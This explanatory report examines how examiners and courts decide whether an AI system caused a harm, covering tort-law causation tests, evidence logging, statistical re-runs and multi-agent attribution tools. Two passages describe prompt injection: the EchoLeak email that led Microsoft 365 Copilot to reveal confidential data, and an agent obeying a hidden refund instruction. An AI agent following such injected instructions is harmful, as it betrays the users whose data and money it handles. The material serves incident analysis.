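# Establishing whether an AI system caused a harm when expert examiners disagree

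## What has to be decided, and who decides it

When a person is harmed after an artificial intelligence (AI) system gave advice, made a decision or took an action, somebody usually has to decide whether the system caused the harm. A court may need the answer before it can award compensation, and the company that built the system may need it before it can correct anything. The answer is seldom obvious because there are nearly always other possible causes, such as an illness the person already had or a professional who trusted the system's output. The experts who investigate often disagree. In this report, an "examiner" is any expert whom a court, company or agency asks to say whether a given act, product or system caused a harm.

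English courts have yet to settle how they will treat claims of this kind. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce concluded that judges can deal with AI harms by extending existing law, chiefly contract and negligence (failure to take reasonable care). The methods for deciding what caused a harm also come from older fields, namely tort law (the branch of civil law under which injured people claim compensation from those who wronged them) and medicine, where experts have argued over causes for much longer.

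### The missed-lump case

The following case and its figures are invented. A health app tells a user that a lump is harmless. The user's family doctor sees the app's report and does not examine the lump further. The user then skips a follow-up visit. Nine months later doctors find cancer, and the user dies. Full damages for the death would be $1,000,000.

Three examiners study the records. They agree that the user's chance of survival after the delay was 20%, but disagree about what it would have been without the delay.

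| Examiner | Survival with prompt treatment | Survival after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% |
| B | 45% | 20% |
| C | 25% | 20% |

All three think the delay made survival less likely. They disagree about what would have happened if the user had been treated straight away. The size and type of the tumour may give clues, but nobody could observe that outcome, because treatment was delayed.

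### Four separate questions

Suppose the user's family says that the app caused the death, and the developer replies that the doctor should have examined the lump. Both could be right, because the case involves several separate questions. Did the app's answer contribute in fact to the death? Was the developer at fault, or the app defective? Is the link between that wrong and the death close enough for a court to hold the developer legally responsible? How should a court divide responsibility among the developer, the doctor and the user (apportionment)? Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that an AI has no legal personhood and so cannot be liable for anything, which means the app itself would bear no share.

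Lawyers call contribution in fact "cause in fact", and they usually apply the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the act or defect complained of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the conventional view that this is a factual question, to be settled with the best available science.

Fault is a separate question from causation. A badly built app may make no difference to the outcome, if the user would have died of the cancer however early it was treated. An app can also cause harm without anyone having been careless, since even a well-tested program will sometimes be wrong. For a narrow tool such as one that reads medical scans, the taskforce thought that a developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors which radiologists would struggle to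 spot. A court could examine what the developer knew and did, and find it at fault, without asking whether a particular error changed a patient's outcome. Conversely, A&O Shearman report that a hospital trust using an outside supplier's diagnostic tool could be liable for harm from a fault in the tool even after taking every reasonable precaution, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

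Legal closeness is called "proximate" or "legal" cause. In a well-known example from the British judge Lord Hoffmann, a doctor carelessly declares a mountaineer's bad knee fit. The mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have called off, and is hurt in an accident that has nothing to do with his knee. The doctor's carelessness passes the but-for test, yet the doctor is not liable, because the duty to examine the knee existed to protect the climber from the knee giving way. The missed-lump case is difficult for a different reason, because two people acted, or failed to act, between the app's answer and the death. Under the Anglo-American rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a later human act breaks the chain only if it meets several conditions, including serious culpability, which usually means intention and sometimes recklessness. Under that rule, a doctor's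 mere carelessness would not free the developer from liability. Scholars dispute whether such rulings are findings of fact or decisions of policy.

If the doctor's mistake did not break the chain of causation, the app still contributed to the harm, and the mistake affects how liability is divided. When a harm would not have happened without each of several people's acts, each act is a cause of it, and courts commonly hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole harm. When courts divide liability among the wrongdoers, they may weigh how much each was at fault and how strongly each one's conduct was connected with the harm.

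Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code keeps these issues separate. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

### Who decides, and how sure they must be

The developer's own investigators are often the first to examine a case, since they hold the system's records. Their main aim is to prevent a repetition, and no general legal standard fixes how sure they must be before they change something. The consequences of a mistake in either direction matter more. An unnecessary correction to the app's advice about lumps would do little harm, so a reasonable suspicion is enough to justify one. Withdrawing an app that helps many other people requires stronger evidence. Scientists reason in much the same way outside court. According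 to the American Law Institute's summary of US injury law, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, caution may lead them to declare a doubtful substance toxic because the possible harm is so much greater than the benefit of using it.

Regulators want to hear of danger early, so the threshold for a first report can be very low. Under US rules, for example, a medical device manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report any information that "reasonably suggests" that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, according to the eCFR section *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), it is enough that the device may have been a factor, including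 through user error. A company that files a report does not necessarily admit that its device was to blame, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 803.16* (2013). If the invented health app were a device under these rules, its developer would almost certainly have to report the death, even if its own staff agreed with examiner C. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of "serious incidents", which include harms that a system led to only indirectly.

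A regulator that goes further and restricts a product is still deciding a different question from a court. Schachtman Law's *Improper Reliance upon Regulatory Risk Assessments in Civil Litigation* quotes the legal scholar Margaret Berger, who wrote in a manual for US judges that proof of risk and proof of causation are somewhat different questions because assessing a risk often involves weighing costs against benefits. An agency can have good reason to ban a product without being able to name anyone the product injured.

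Compensation bodies are closer to courts. Some countries run no-fault schemes, which are funds that pay for an injury without proof that anyone was negligent. Several of these cover iatrogenic injury, meaning injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. The body running such a scheme still has to separate the effects of the care from the effects of the illness, and its own rules set how probable the connection must be. Late diagnosis is a difficult case because the disease does the damage and the care fails to stop it.

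In a civil court, the claimant must prove causation on the balance of probabilities, which US lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The judge or jury must find it more likely than not that the defendant's wrong caused the harm. If they can't decide, the claimant loses. Many scientists would want stronger evidence before publishing a finding, but the American Law Institute's drafters warn judges against borrowing scientists' thresholds, because how much evidence permits a reasonable inference is a legal question. The taskforce expected the but-for test to remain workable in many AI cases. According to the Law Gazette, it also accepted that "liability gaps" may emerge where it is hard to prove that an autonomous system caused harm.

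So the same death could lead to a corrected app, a report to the regulator, and then a lawsuit that fails for lack of proof, without anyone involved having made a mistake.

### What an examiner does

An examiner's expertise bears mainly on contribution in fact. *A review of causal inference in forensic medicine* (Meilia, Freeman and Zeegers, 2020) describes the medical expert as estimating how probable it is that the act made the difference, and the judge or jury as drawing the legal conclusion. This arrangement is awkward because the expert gives a probability, but the court needs a yes or no answer.

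The examiner normally begins with general causation, which is whether a thing of this kind can cause a harm of this kind in anyone, and then turns to specific causation, which is whether it caused this harm in this person. As Meilia and colleagues put it, the suspect has to be ruled in before its rivals are ruled out. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues stress in *Differential Etiology* that proof of general causation is not enough in claims over toxic substances. In the missed-lump case, the general question is whether false reassurance can lead to a death. It can, if a nine-month delay lets some cancers of this type grow beyond cure, and none of the three examiners denies this. They disagree about how likely it is that the delay made this user's cancer incurable. The two stages help examiners reason in order, but not every claimant has to prove each one separately. The Restatement text in Open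 Casebook gives the example of a disease with only one known cause, where proof that the substance can cause the disease more or less settles whether it caused the patient's case.

To establish specific causation, the examiner has to imagine the same events with only the suspected cause changed. For example, the examiner might ask whether a driver who died in a head-on collision would have died at that moment if he had worn a seatbelt. The examiner needs to describe the imagined alternative, or baseline, carefully. "Without the app" might mean no app at all, an app that gave the right answer, or a competent nurse on the telephone, and the user's prospects might differ in each case. The figures from examiners A, B and C compare prompt treatment with late treatment, so they don't show whether a better answer from the app would have led the user to get treatment promptly.

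Experts' wording can also cause confusion. Meilia and colleagues describe an elderly person with a head injury, signs of a heart attack and alcohol in the blood. One expert may name the head injury as the cause of death, another the heart attack, and a third all of them acting together. It may be unclear whether these experts disagree about what happened in the body or only about what "cause" means. Some experts also speak of "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", which has no scientific meaning and can mislead a court about how objective the opinion is. The missed-lump examiners, however, have given numbers for the same two quantities, so it is clear where they differ.

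### Why medicine is a useful comparison

Some injuries hardly need an examiner. When a passenger breaks a leg in a serious car crash, we can identify the cause from common experience, and there is no obvious alternative. The causes of a disease are harder to establish, because many diseases have several causes, some of them unknown, and the biology is difficult to observe. The American Law Institute uses this contrast to explain why courts struggle with toxic substances, but it also applies well to AI. People consult a health app because they already suspect that something is wrong, so the victim was often at risk before the app responded.

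A claim does not fail just because the victim was already at risk. Under an old common-law rule, a wrongdoer is liable even if the injury was possible only because of the victim's abnormal weakness. Evidence that the victim's illness would have caused the same harm anyway usually does defeat the claim, but neither the examiner nor anyone else can observe what would have happened without the wrongful act. Meilia and colleagues write that a causal link is always an inference, with no guarantee that the inference is right.

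A doctor who diagnoses an infection can prescribe a drug and see whether the patient gets better, and if the patient dies, an autopsy may show what the illness was. No such test exists for an opinion about causation. Examiner A will never find out whether the user would have lived. Long experience should therefore count for less as a qualification, because examiners learn most from experience when they find out whether they were right. Yet according to Meilia and colleagues, forensic practitioners tend to rely more on experience and custom than on evidence, and their methods vary substantially from one expert to the next. Doctors and lawyers have long worked under these conditions. Researchers have measured how much medical experts disagree, and several countries have set up bodies that reach decisions despite the disagreement.

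The comparison is imperfect because nobody can treat the same patient twice, but an investigator who has the model, its settings and the user's inputs can run an AI system again. A&O Shearman report that the taskforce thought simulations with different inputs or guardrails might help to prove causation. In the missed-lump case, a rerun could show what a corrected app would have told the user, but not whether the doctor would then have examined the lump or how the cancer would have responded to earlier treatment.

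## Preserving the evidence and re-running the system

Examiners need records of an AI system's inputs and set-up to re-run it, and developers may delete those records within weeks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, the developer normally stores nothing. In the missed-lump case, doctors found the cancer nine months later, so a developer with a 30-day limit would have deleted the conversation about eight months before anyone had a reason to ask for it.

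### What to secure first

An investigator should therefore stop any deletion before arguing about causes, and then collect the following.

| Evidence | Why it matters | What nobody can decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation or action log | It contains the user's words and the system's answers or actions | Whether the harmful output occurred at all, and what to feed into a re-run |
| Exact model version | Versions of one product can behave differently | Whether a re-run tests the system that was in use or its successor |
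| System instructions (the developer's standing text for the model) | One added line can change the answers | Whether the fault lay in the instructions or in the model |
| Settings, including the hardware | They affect how often an output appears | Whether a failure rate measured today applied on the day |
| Tool calls and their results | A tool may supply false information or carry out the harmful act | Whether the system erred or relied on bad data |
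| Safeguard triggers | They show which protections ran | Whether a safeguard was absent, failed, or worked and went unheeded |
| What the human saw | A warning in the log may never have reached the screen | Whether the output could have influenced the person |
| Later changes to the model or product | A repair can remove the fault from the current version | Whether good behaviour today says anything about the past |

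In the missed-lump case, the user's phone might still hold the conversation, but almost certainly not the system instructions or the safeguard records. The investigator would also need the report exactly as the doctor saw it, in case it included a warning that the user's screen did not show.

AI agents carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a bank account. Ezell and colleagues worked out which records to keep for these agents by asking which would confirm or exclude each of three kinds of cause. The first kind lies in the system, such as its training, instructions or surrounding software. The second lies in the context, meaning the task, the tools and the information that reached the agent. The third, which they call cognitive errors, consists of visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted.

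They recommend that every incident report name the exact version, settings and tools, and include a redacted log where possible. The developer should keep a fuller record of every component's inputs and outputs, the changes in each version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the event. After a serious incident, investigators might also need secure access to the same model in the same environment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives a reason to record who authorised what, since an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user.

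Ezell and colleagues illustrate the gap with EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but outsiders could not tell from the public notices whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. The model's written reasoning might help, although such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. The framework is still a proposal. Ezell and colleagues do not test whether investigators who follow it find the right cause more often, and the framework relies largely on developers' goodwill.

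An outside investigator with only the model's name and version would have had little chance of finding the causes of a 2026 case. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding assistant to three changes in the product around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept erasing earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, and added an instruction to keep replies short. Its staff could not reproduce the problems at first, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug. They later removed lines from the system instructions to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance.

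### What an expert could prove from logs in 2022

Even good logs can fail to establish what caused a harm. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) imagined a street-cleaning robot that hits a baby stroller in front of a similarly coloured advertising banner. The vision system may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner, perhaps because an update had raised the confidence required to classify something as an obstacle. Alternatively, vandals may have put stickers on the banner to confuse the robot, a hacker may have taken control of it, the operator may have been late installing a repair, or the remote supervisor may not have been paying attention.

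In the study, the victim's expert had full access to the records. The expert might show that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected objects and that the raw sensor data looked sound. That would suggest a link between the missed detection and the collision, but it would not rule out that the stroller had rolled into the robot. The manufacturer could also show that the same robot would have stopped in almost the same scene under slightly different light. Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that the law should ease the victim's burden of proof.

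The lighting defence is weaker than it looks. If a robot stops in a nearly identical scene, that only shows that the failure was not certain to happen. Comparing how often the robot fails with and without the suspected fault would be more useful. Since 2022 researchers have built tools that measure this for systems based on language models. Access to the evidence has changed less, because the manufacturer usually still holds the logs and a victim may need a court order to see them.

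### Running the same case many times

A language model normally chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but turning it down to zero does not remove all variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a different result. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number can give 0 instead of 0.1. A tiny difference like this can change one word, and then everything after it. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, a blog post about the work, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies. *Understanding and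 Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors can also affect the replies.

One re-run therefore proves very little. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that a single run of one prompt can only give a failure rate of zero or one. Ideally, the investigator first defines what counts as a harmful output. The investigator should then restore the version, instructions and settings in use at the time, feed in the logged conversation up to the harmful answer, and have the system answer many times. The investigator then changes only the suspected defect and repeats the runs.

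Suppose that the missed-lump app lacked a safeguard that stops it from calling a lump harmless. In this invented test, the harmful output appears in 12 of 200 runs of the app as deployed (6%), and in 1 of 200 runs with the safeguard restored (0.5%). The safeguard would have prevented about eleven in twelve such outputs:

(12 − 1) / 12 ≈ 92%

These counts are small. The 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance variation, run from 3.5% to 10.2% for the app as deployed and from 0.1% to 2.8% with the safeguard. For the share prevented, the interval runs from roughly 37% to 99%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since a safeguard with no effect would produce a split this uneven only about three times in a thousand. But if the true share were 37%, the safeguard would probably not have prevented this particular output. More runs would help and are usually inexpensive, though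 they would not correct for testing the wrong version. With 2,000 runs of each version and the same proportions, the interval for the share prevented would narrow to about 84% to 96%.

The developer might point out that the app gave an acceptable answer in 188 of the 200 runs. This is the lighting defence again, and it fails because the log shows that this user received one of the harmful answers.

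The 92% applies to outputs, not deaths, because a re-run cannot show what the user or the doctor would have done after a better answer. Long conversations are also hard to re-run, because once the system gives a different answer, the user's recorded replies no longer fit and someone has to guess what the user would have written. Real-world actions are a problem too, since an investigator cannot send a real payment 200 times. For this reason, Shah (2026) used simulated tools in *Causal Agent Replay*.

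### When several agents were involved

Shah's method also tries to find the step that went wrong. In his example, a customer-service agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision made one step earlier. Shah's program repeats one step at a time and lets the run continue from there. Repeating an early step also repeats all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. The program therefore picks the last step that measurably changes the outcome when repeated. It found the right step in an artificial case with a known answer.

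*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser test. A language model proposes several corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if even one of them makes the run succeed. This test is useful for finding a repair but gives weaker evidence of causation, because a sound system might not have made the one correction that worked.

Both methods assume the log can be trusted. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events, but Du and Chen (2026) argue in *Audita* that ordinary logs do not establish who wrote an entry or whether any entries are missing. In their system, every agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states its intended effect. The record is also sealed so that later changes can be detected.

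After an accident, the investigator defines the harm exactly, for example as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. Audita follows the citations back from that event and discards any command whose effect never reached it. It then looks for the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm. In the cases studied, a message's grade is one divided by the size of the smallest such set that includes it. A command that was necessary on its own gets 1. If either of two commands would have been enough to cause the harm, both must be removed to prevent it, so each gets ½. For these cases, Du and Chen prove that the method identifies the same causes as the NESS test, a legal test for overlapping causes. The grades need not add up to one, and they are not shares of the damages. Before reporting a cause, Audita re-runs the events without it to check that the risk of harm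 falls.

An omission can also be a cause. Suppose a supervising agent had a duty to stop the machines when a person entered but didn't send the command. Audita inserts the missing command and checks whether the accident still happens. Someone has to register these duties in advance. Audita finds an agent culpable only if the agent both breached a duty and helped to cause the harm. An agent that skipped a check is therefore not culpable if the check would have made no difference, and neither is an agent that helped to cause the harm while following every rule.

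Du and Chen tested this on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, with deliberately inserted faults, and on simulated robot accidents modelled partly on 42 public accident records. In 138 of the 145 mathematics failures, the model that made the mistake and the model that combined the answers both helped cause the failure, so naming only one of them would have been wrong. The error in the table is the total gap between a method's grades and the correct ones.

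| Method | Error, mathematics teams | Average error, robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Averaging over combinations of steps (Shapley values) | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita without access to the correct answers to the mathematics problems did slightly better, at 0.159. In 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused, Audita never identified an agent as the cause. The language models did so every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none". These models were fairly old, though, and the main one, Qwen2.5-72B, dates from 2024. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned log, they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. The same forgeries did not change Audita's verdict on the signed record.

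The comparison favours Audita in one respect, because the correct grades depend on the same registered duties. Without the duties, Audita did no better on the mathematics failures than changing one step at a time. When Du and Chen kept the facts fixed and altered only the duties, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases, so whoever writes the duties has a lot of influence over who is blamed.

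Audita also needs conditions that many real systems don't meet. Agents have to communicate through the recorded channel, and when Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, 0.157 of the responsibility went undetected. On existing logs from systems that nobody could re-run, Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models reading the same logs. It has not been tested on a real robot or a commercial system, and it does not cover harm that builds up gradually.

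Exact re-runs require fixed models on a controlled server. Without these, Audita relies on repeated runs and a very cautious statistical rule. With 200 runs of each version, the harm rate would have to fall by about 21 percentage points before Audita reported a cause with 95% confidence. The safeguard in the missed-lump example lowered the rate by only 5.5 points, so Audita would not report a cause until it had roughly 2,900 runs of each version.

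Even then, an app that followed every registered rule and still called the lump harmless would count as a cause but not as culpable. Du and Chen prove that no audit that uses only the record can identify every honest mistake of this kind without also finding agents that followed the rules culpable. Audita could treat the doctor's missing examination as an omission if it had a model of what an examination would have led to.

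## The but-for test, and what courts use when causes overlap

Once the records show what an AI system did, an examiner has to ask whether its actions made any difference to the harm. The usual tool is the but-for test, which *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), a UK Supreme Court decision, treats as a basic principle of English tort law. An examiner can apply the test in four steps.

1. Name the act or defect complained of, as narrowly as the evidence allows.
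2. Choose the baseline.
3. Change only the act or defect, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Ask what would probably have followed. If the same harm would have happened anyway, the act or defect was not a but-for cause.

At the third step, people often remove more than the wrongful act. In *The Empire Jamaica*, an English shipping case, the owners sent a ship to sea without properly licensed officers, and it was in a collision after the unlicensed pilot fell asleep. Removing the pilot altogether might have prevented the collision, but the owners' wrong was that he had no licence, and he would have fallen asleep even with one.

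### Three baselines for one death

The second step causes more trouble with AI, because a system can naturally be compared with several things. Suppose everyone in the missed-lump case agrees on some further invented facts. The user avoided doctors and would have told nobody about the lump. The family doctor learned of it only because the app sent its report. A sound app would have urged an examination that week, the user would have gone, and the doctor would have examined the lump. A competent nurse on the phone would have advised seeing a doctor if the lump was still there after six weeks, and the user would have done so.

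| Baseline | What would have followed | On examiner A's figures | On B's or C's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | The same nine-month delay | No difference | No difference |
| A sound app | Prompt treatment | The user would probably have lived | The user would probably have died anyway |
| A competent nurse | Treatment about six weeks late | Depends on how far the cancer grew in six weeks | The user would probably have died anyway |

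An examiner who compares the app with no app will report that it made no difference. A colleague who accepts all the same facts, including examiner A's survival figures, but compares the app with a sound one will report that it probably caused the user's death. They agree about what happened and about what would have happened in each case.

The right baseline depends on the complaint. According to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the comparison is with what would have happened if the defendant had acted lawfully. If the family complains that the developer built the app badly, the lawful alternative is a sound app, and the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that it need not have offered one. If a clinic carelessly replaced its telephone nurse with the app, the better comparison is with the nurse. If the complaint is that nobody should have released such a product,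 the comparison is with having no app.

Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, propose a test that uses "no algorithm" as its baseline. It compares how much a protected characteristic, such as race, changes the outcome under the algorithm with how much it changed the outcome when people made the decisions. Suppose that belonging to a minority lowers an applicant's chance of a loan by 10 percentage points, whether bank staff or the algorithm decides. The test gives zero, because the algorithm has copied the old discrimination without adding to it. Another test in the paper keeps the algorithm and changes only the applicant's race, and it detects the 10-point difference. A bank could therefore pass an audit of its decision to automate and still be discriminating against every minority applicant. Because the result depends on the baseline,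 an examiner's report should name its baseline in the first line.

### When either cause would have been enough

Even with an agreed baseline, the but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. Suppose a hospital uses two AI agents, made by different companies, to manage its equipment. Both wrongly switch off the same vaccine freezer at the same instant, and the vaccines spoil. Each company can truthfully say that the vaccines would have spoiled even without its own agent's command. Under the test, neither company caused the loss, although together they plainly did.

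The legal scholar Richard Wright's answer was the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) sets it out as three checks. The suspected cause and the harm must both have happened. The suspected cause must belong to a set of actual conditions that guaranteed the harm, whatever happened outside the set. And without the suspected cause, the rest of the set must not guarantee the harm.

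In the freezer example, the first agent's command and the fact that the freezer responds to such commands together guarantee that the power goes off, whatever the second agent does. Without the command, the remaining condition would not guarantee that outcome. The first command was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the second.

If the first command arrives one second before the other, the freezer is already off when the later command arrives, so the later command does nothing. Under the but-for test, the first agent still doesn't count as a cause, because the freezer would have gone off a second later anyway. The NESS test sensibly identifies only the first command as a cause if the examiner applies it to each step in turn. The first command cut the power, and the loss of power spoiled the vaccines.

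Applying the NESS test link by link can have an odd result, as Beckers shows with an example of two assassins. The quicker one's bullet would make the victim collapse, so the slower one's bullet can hit only if the first does not. Suppose the quicker assassin doesn't shoot and the slower one kills the victim. The absence of the first bullet helped guarantee that the second one hit, so the NESS test counts the quicker assassin's failure to shoot as a cause of death. Beckers calls this absurd. His version of the test adds the condition that the person must have had an alternative that would not have caused the harm through the same chain or any part of it. The quicker assassin's alternative was to shoot, which would have killed the victim through part of that chain, so not shooting no longer counts as a cause.

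### Substantial factor, and the return to but-for

American courts have often dealt with overlap more loosely, by asking jurors whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The Supreme Court of California settled on this test in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). Damechie Mitchell, a 12-year-old who could not swim, drowned on an outing with a friend's family after the friend pushed their paddleboard into deep water and rocked it until it tipped. The jury, which had been told to apply the but-for test under the name "proximate cause", found that the family was negligent but that the negligence was not a proximate cause of the death.

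The court rejected that instruction largely because of its wording. In one experiment, 23% of people misunderstood "proximate cause", some of them taking it to mean "approximate cause". The court thought jurors might look for whatever was nearest to the harm in time or space. It also approved of how the substantial factor test handles two causes that are each enough to produce the harm, and trivial contributions such as a lighted match thrown into a forest fire.

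California still uses but-for reasoning, however. The state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2003), defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. An optional sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. In most cases that sentence turns the test back into but-for, though a judge would have good reason to omit it in the freezer case.

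Massachusetts dropped the substantial factor test for most negligence cases in 2021, in *Doull v. Foster*, which closely resembles the missed-lump case. *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor* (Creedon and Gazda, 2021) reports that Laura Doull complained of shortness of breath three times in the spring of 2011, and that a nurse practitioner, Ann Foster, put it down to allergies and asthma. Doull had a blood clot in her lungs, and later died of a rare disease of the heart and lungs. The experts disagreed about whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped. Clausen Miller's *Change of Course* reports the defence expert's view that the disease had been developing for months, so the outcome would have been the same. The trial judge gave the jury a but-for instruction, and the jury found that Foster had been negligent in missing the clot but that this had not caused the harm.

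Doull's family appealed, arguing that the jury should have heard the substantial factor test. The state's highest court disagreed. It reasoned that cases with several causes don't need a separate test, because the but-for test does not require a sole cause and counts even a small cause if it was necessary. The court also thought "substantial" was too subjective, and worried that jurors might be so struck by serious negligence that they never asked whether it had made any difference. The American Law Institute, whose earlier restatement of the law was the source of the test, had by then rejected it too. Its newer text has a special rule that treats each of several causes as a cause if each was sufficient alone, so the two companies in the freezer case would still not escape liability. The court left the substantial factor test in place for claims over toxic substances, but did not commit to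 keeping it.

Two of the judges agreed with the result but objected to the change. Justice Lowy, writing for both, thought the old test kept jurors' attention on what the parties did, while the but-for test leads them to imagine what might have happened. He expected the change to hurt people with good claims. According to Saunders, Lowy also noted in *Doull v. Foster* that the majority cited few Massachusetts cases when it described the confusion the old test had supposedly caused.

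The wording may have mattered less in *Doull* than this argument suggests. If the jurors believed the defence expert, a Californian instruction with the optional sentence should have led them to the same verdict. Saunders thinks a jury using the looser test might have held Foster responsible, but admits this is speculation. The choice of test matters more when jurors can't tell what would have happened, because they can then more easily decide whether the error was "substantial". Under either test, jurors most need an examiner to say clearly what would have happened without the error.

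### When small contributions add up

Some harms build up gradually from several sources. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw*, which the House of Lords (then the UK's highest court) decided in 1956, a worker developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust from two kinds of machine. His employer was at fault for the dust from only one of them. The judges held that it was enough that the dust from that kind of machine had added to the total in his lungs and so made a "material contribution" to the disease. He did not have to prove that he would have stayed healthy without that dust.

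More dust makes that disease worse, so a court can in principle divide the damage. *Sienkiewicz* notes that later courts have done this in similar cases, sometimes by rough estimate, and have made each employer pay only for its share. The employer in *Bonnington* paid for all the damage because it never argued that it should pay for only part of it.

Suppose scheduling software sets the pace of work in a warehouse, and a fault pushes the pace above the safe limit on some shifts. After two years a worker has a badly worn shoulder. The ordinary shifts strained it too, and might have worn it out by themselves. If every lift did a little damage, the faulty shifts contributed to the injury. If the software's logs show that those shifts accounted for 30% of the strain, a court could make whoever was at fault pay for about 30% of the harm. This reasoning does not work if the injury was a sudden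 tear, because one lift might have caused all of it, and the examiner would have to find out which lift.

### When nobody can tell which cause it was

Often the evidence cannot show whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's fault. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1973), a worker developed dermatitis after working in a hot brick kiln and cycling home caked in brick dust, because his employer provided no showers. The employer was at fault only for the missing showers, not for the dust at work. His doctors could say that a shower would have materially reduced the risk, but not that it would probably have prevented the disease, so he would have lost under a strict but-for test. The House of Lords found in his favour, and Lord Reid saw no substantial practical difference between materially increasing a risk and materially contributing to the injury.

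Lord Salmon defended this result with an example. Suppose that 52% of workers would get dermatitis even with showers, and 90% without them. The employer would pay nothing for failing to provide showers, because a worker would more likely than not have fallen ill even with them. If the risk rose only from 48% to 60%, he thought, the employer would have to pay. Lord Salmon was right that the first outcome looks unjust, but his second example is mistaken. Of every 60 workers who fell ill without showers, 48 would presumably have fallen ill anyway, so that employer would not be liable under a strict but-for test either.

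If an increase in risk is enough, almost anyone who was careless near a sick person could be liable. The House of Lords faced this problem in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). Martin Wilsher was born nearly three months early. Hospital staff put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, which could make his oxygen readings misleadingly low, and he may have received too much oxygen as a result. He went blind in one eye and lost most of the sight in the other. Excess oxygen was one of five possible causes. The other four were conditions common in premature babies, and Martin had had all of them.

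Eight medical experts gave evidence, four for each side, and the judgment describes an "irreconcilable conflict of opinion" about the cause. The trial judge had required the hospital authority to prove that its mistake did no harm, and awarded Martin £116,199 when it could not. The House of Lords held that the burden of proof lay with Martin. In *McGhee* everyone knew that brick dust had caused the dermatitis, and the only doubt was whether the extra time without washing had mattered. In *Wilsher* the experts did not agree that oxygen had played a part. Failing to guard against one of five possible causes is not evidence that it caused the damage. Martin was almost ten when the judges ordered a new trial on causation.

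The House of Lords relaxed the rule again in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers, one after another, had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Since a single fibre might be enough to start it, no worker could prove whose asbestos was responsible. The court held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham acknowledged that this might be unfair to an employer who had not caused the disease, but thought it much more unfair to leave the victim with nothing. He limited the exception to cases where every employer had broken a duty to protect the worker from asbestos, where the claimant could effectively rule out any cause except asbestos at work, and where science could not identify the source.

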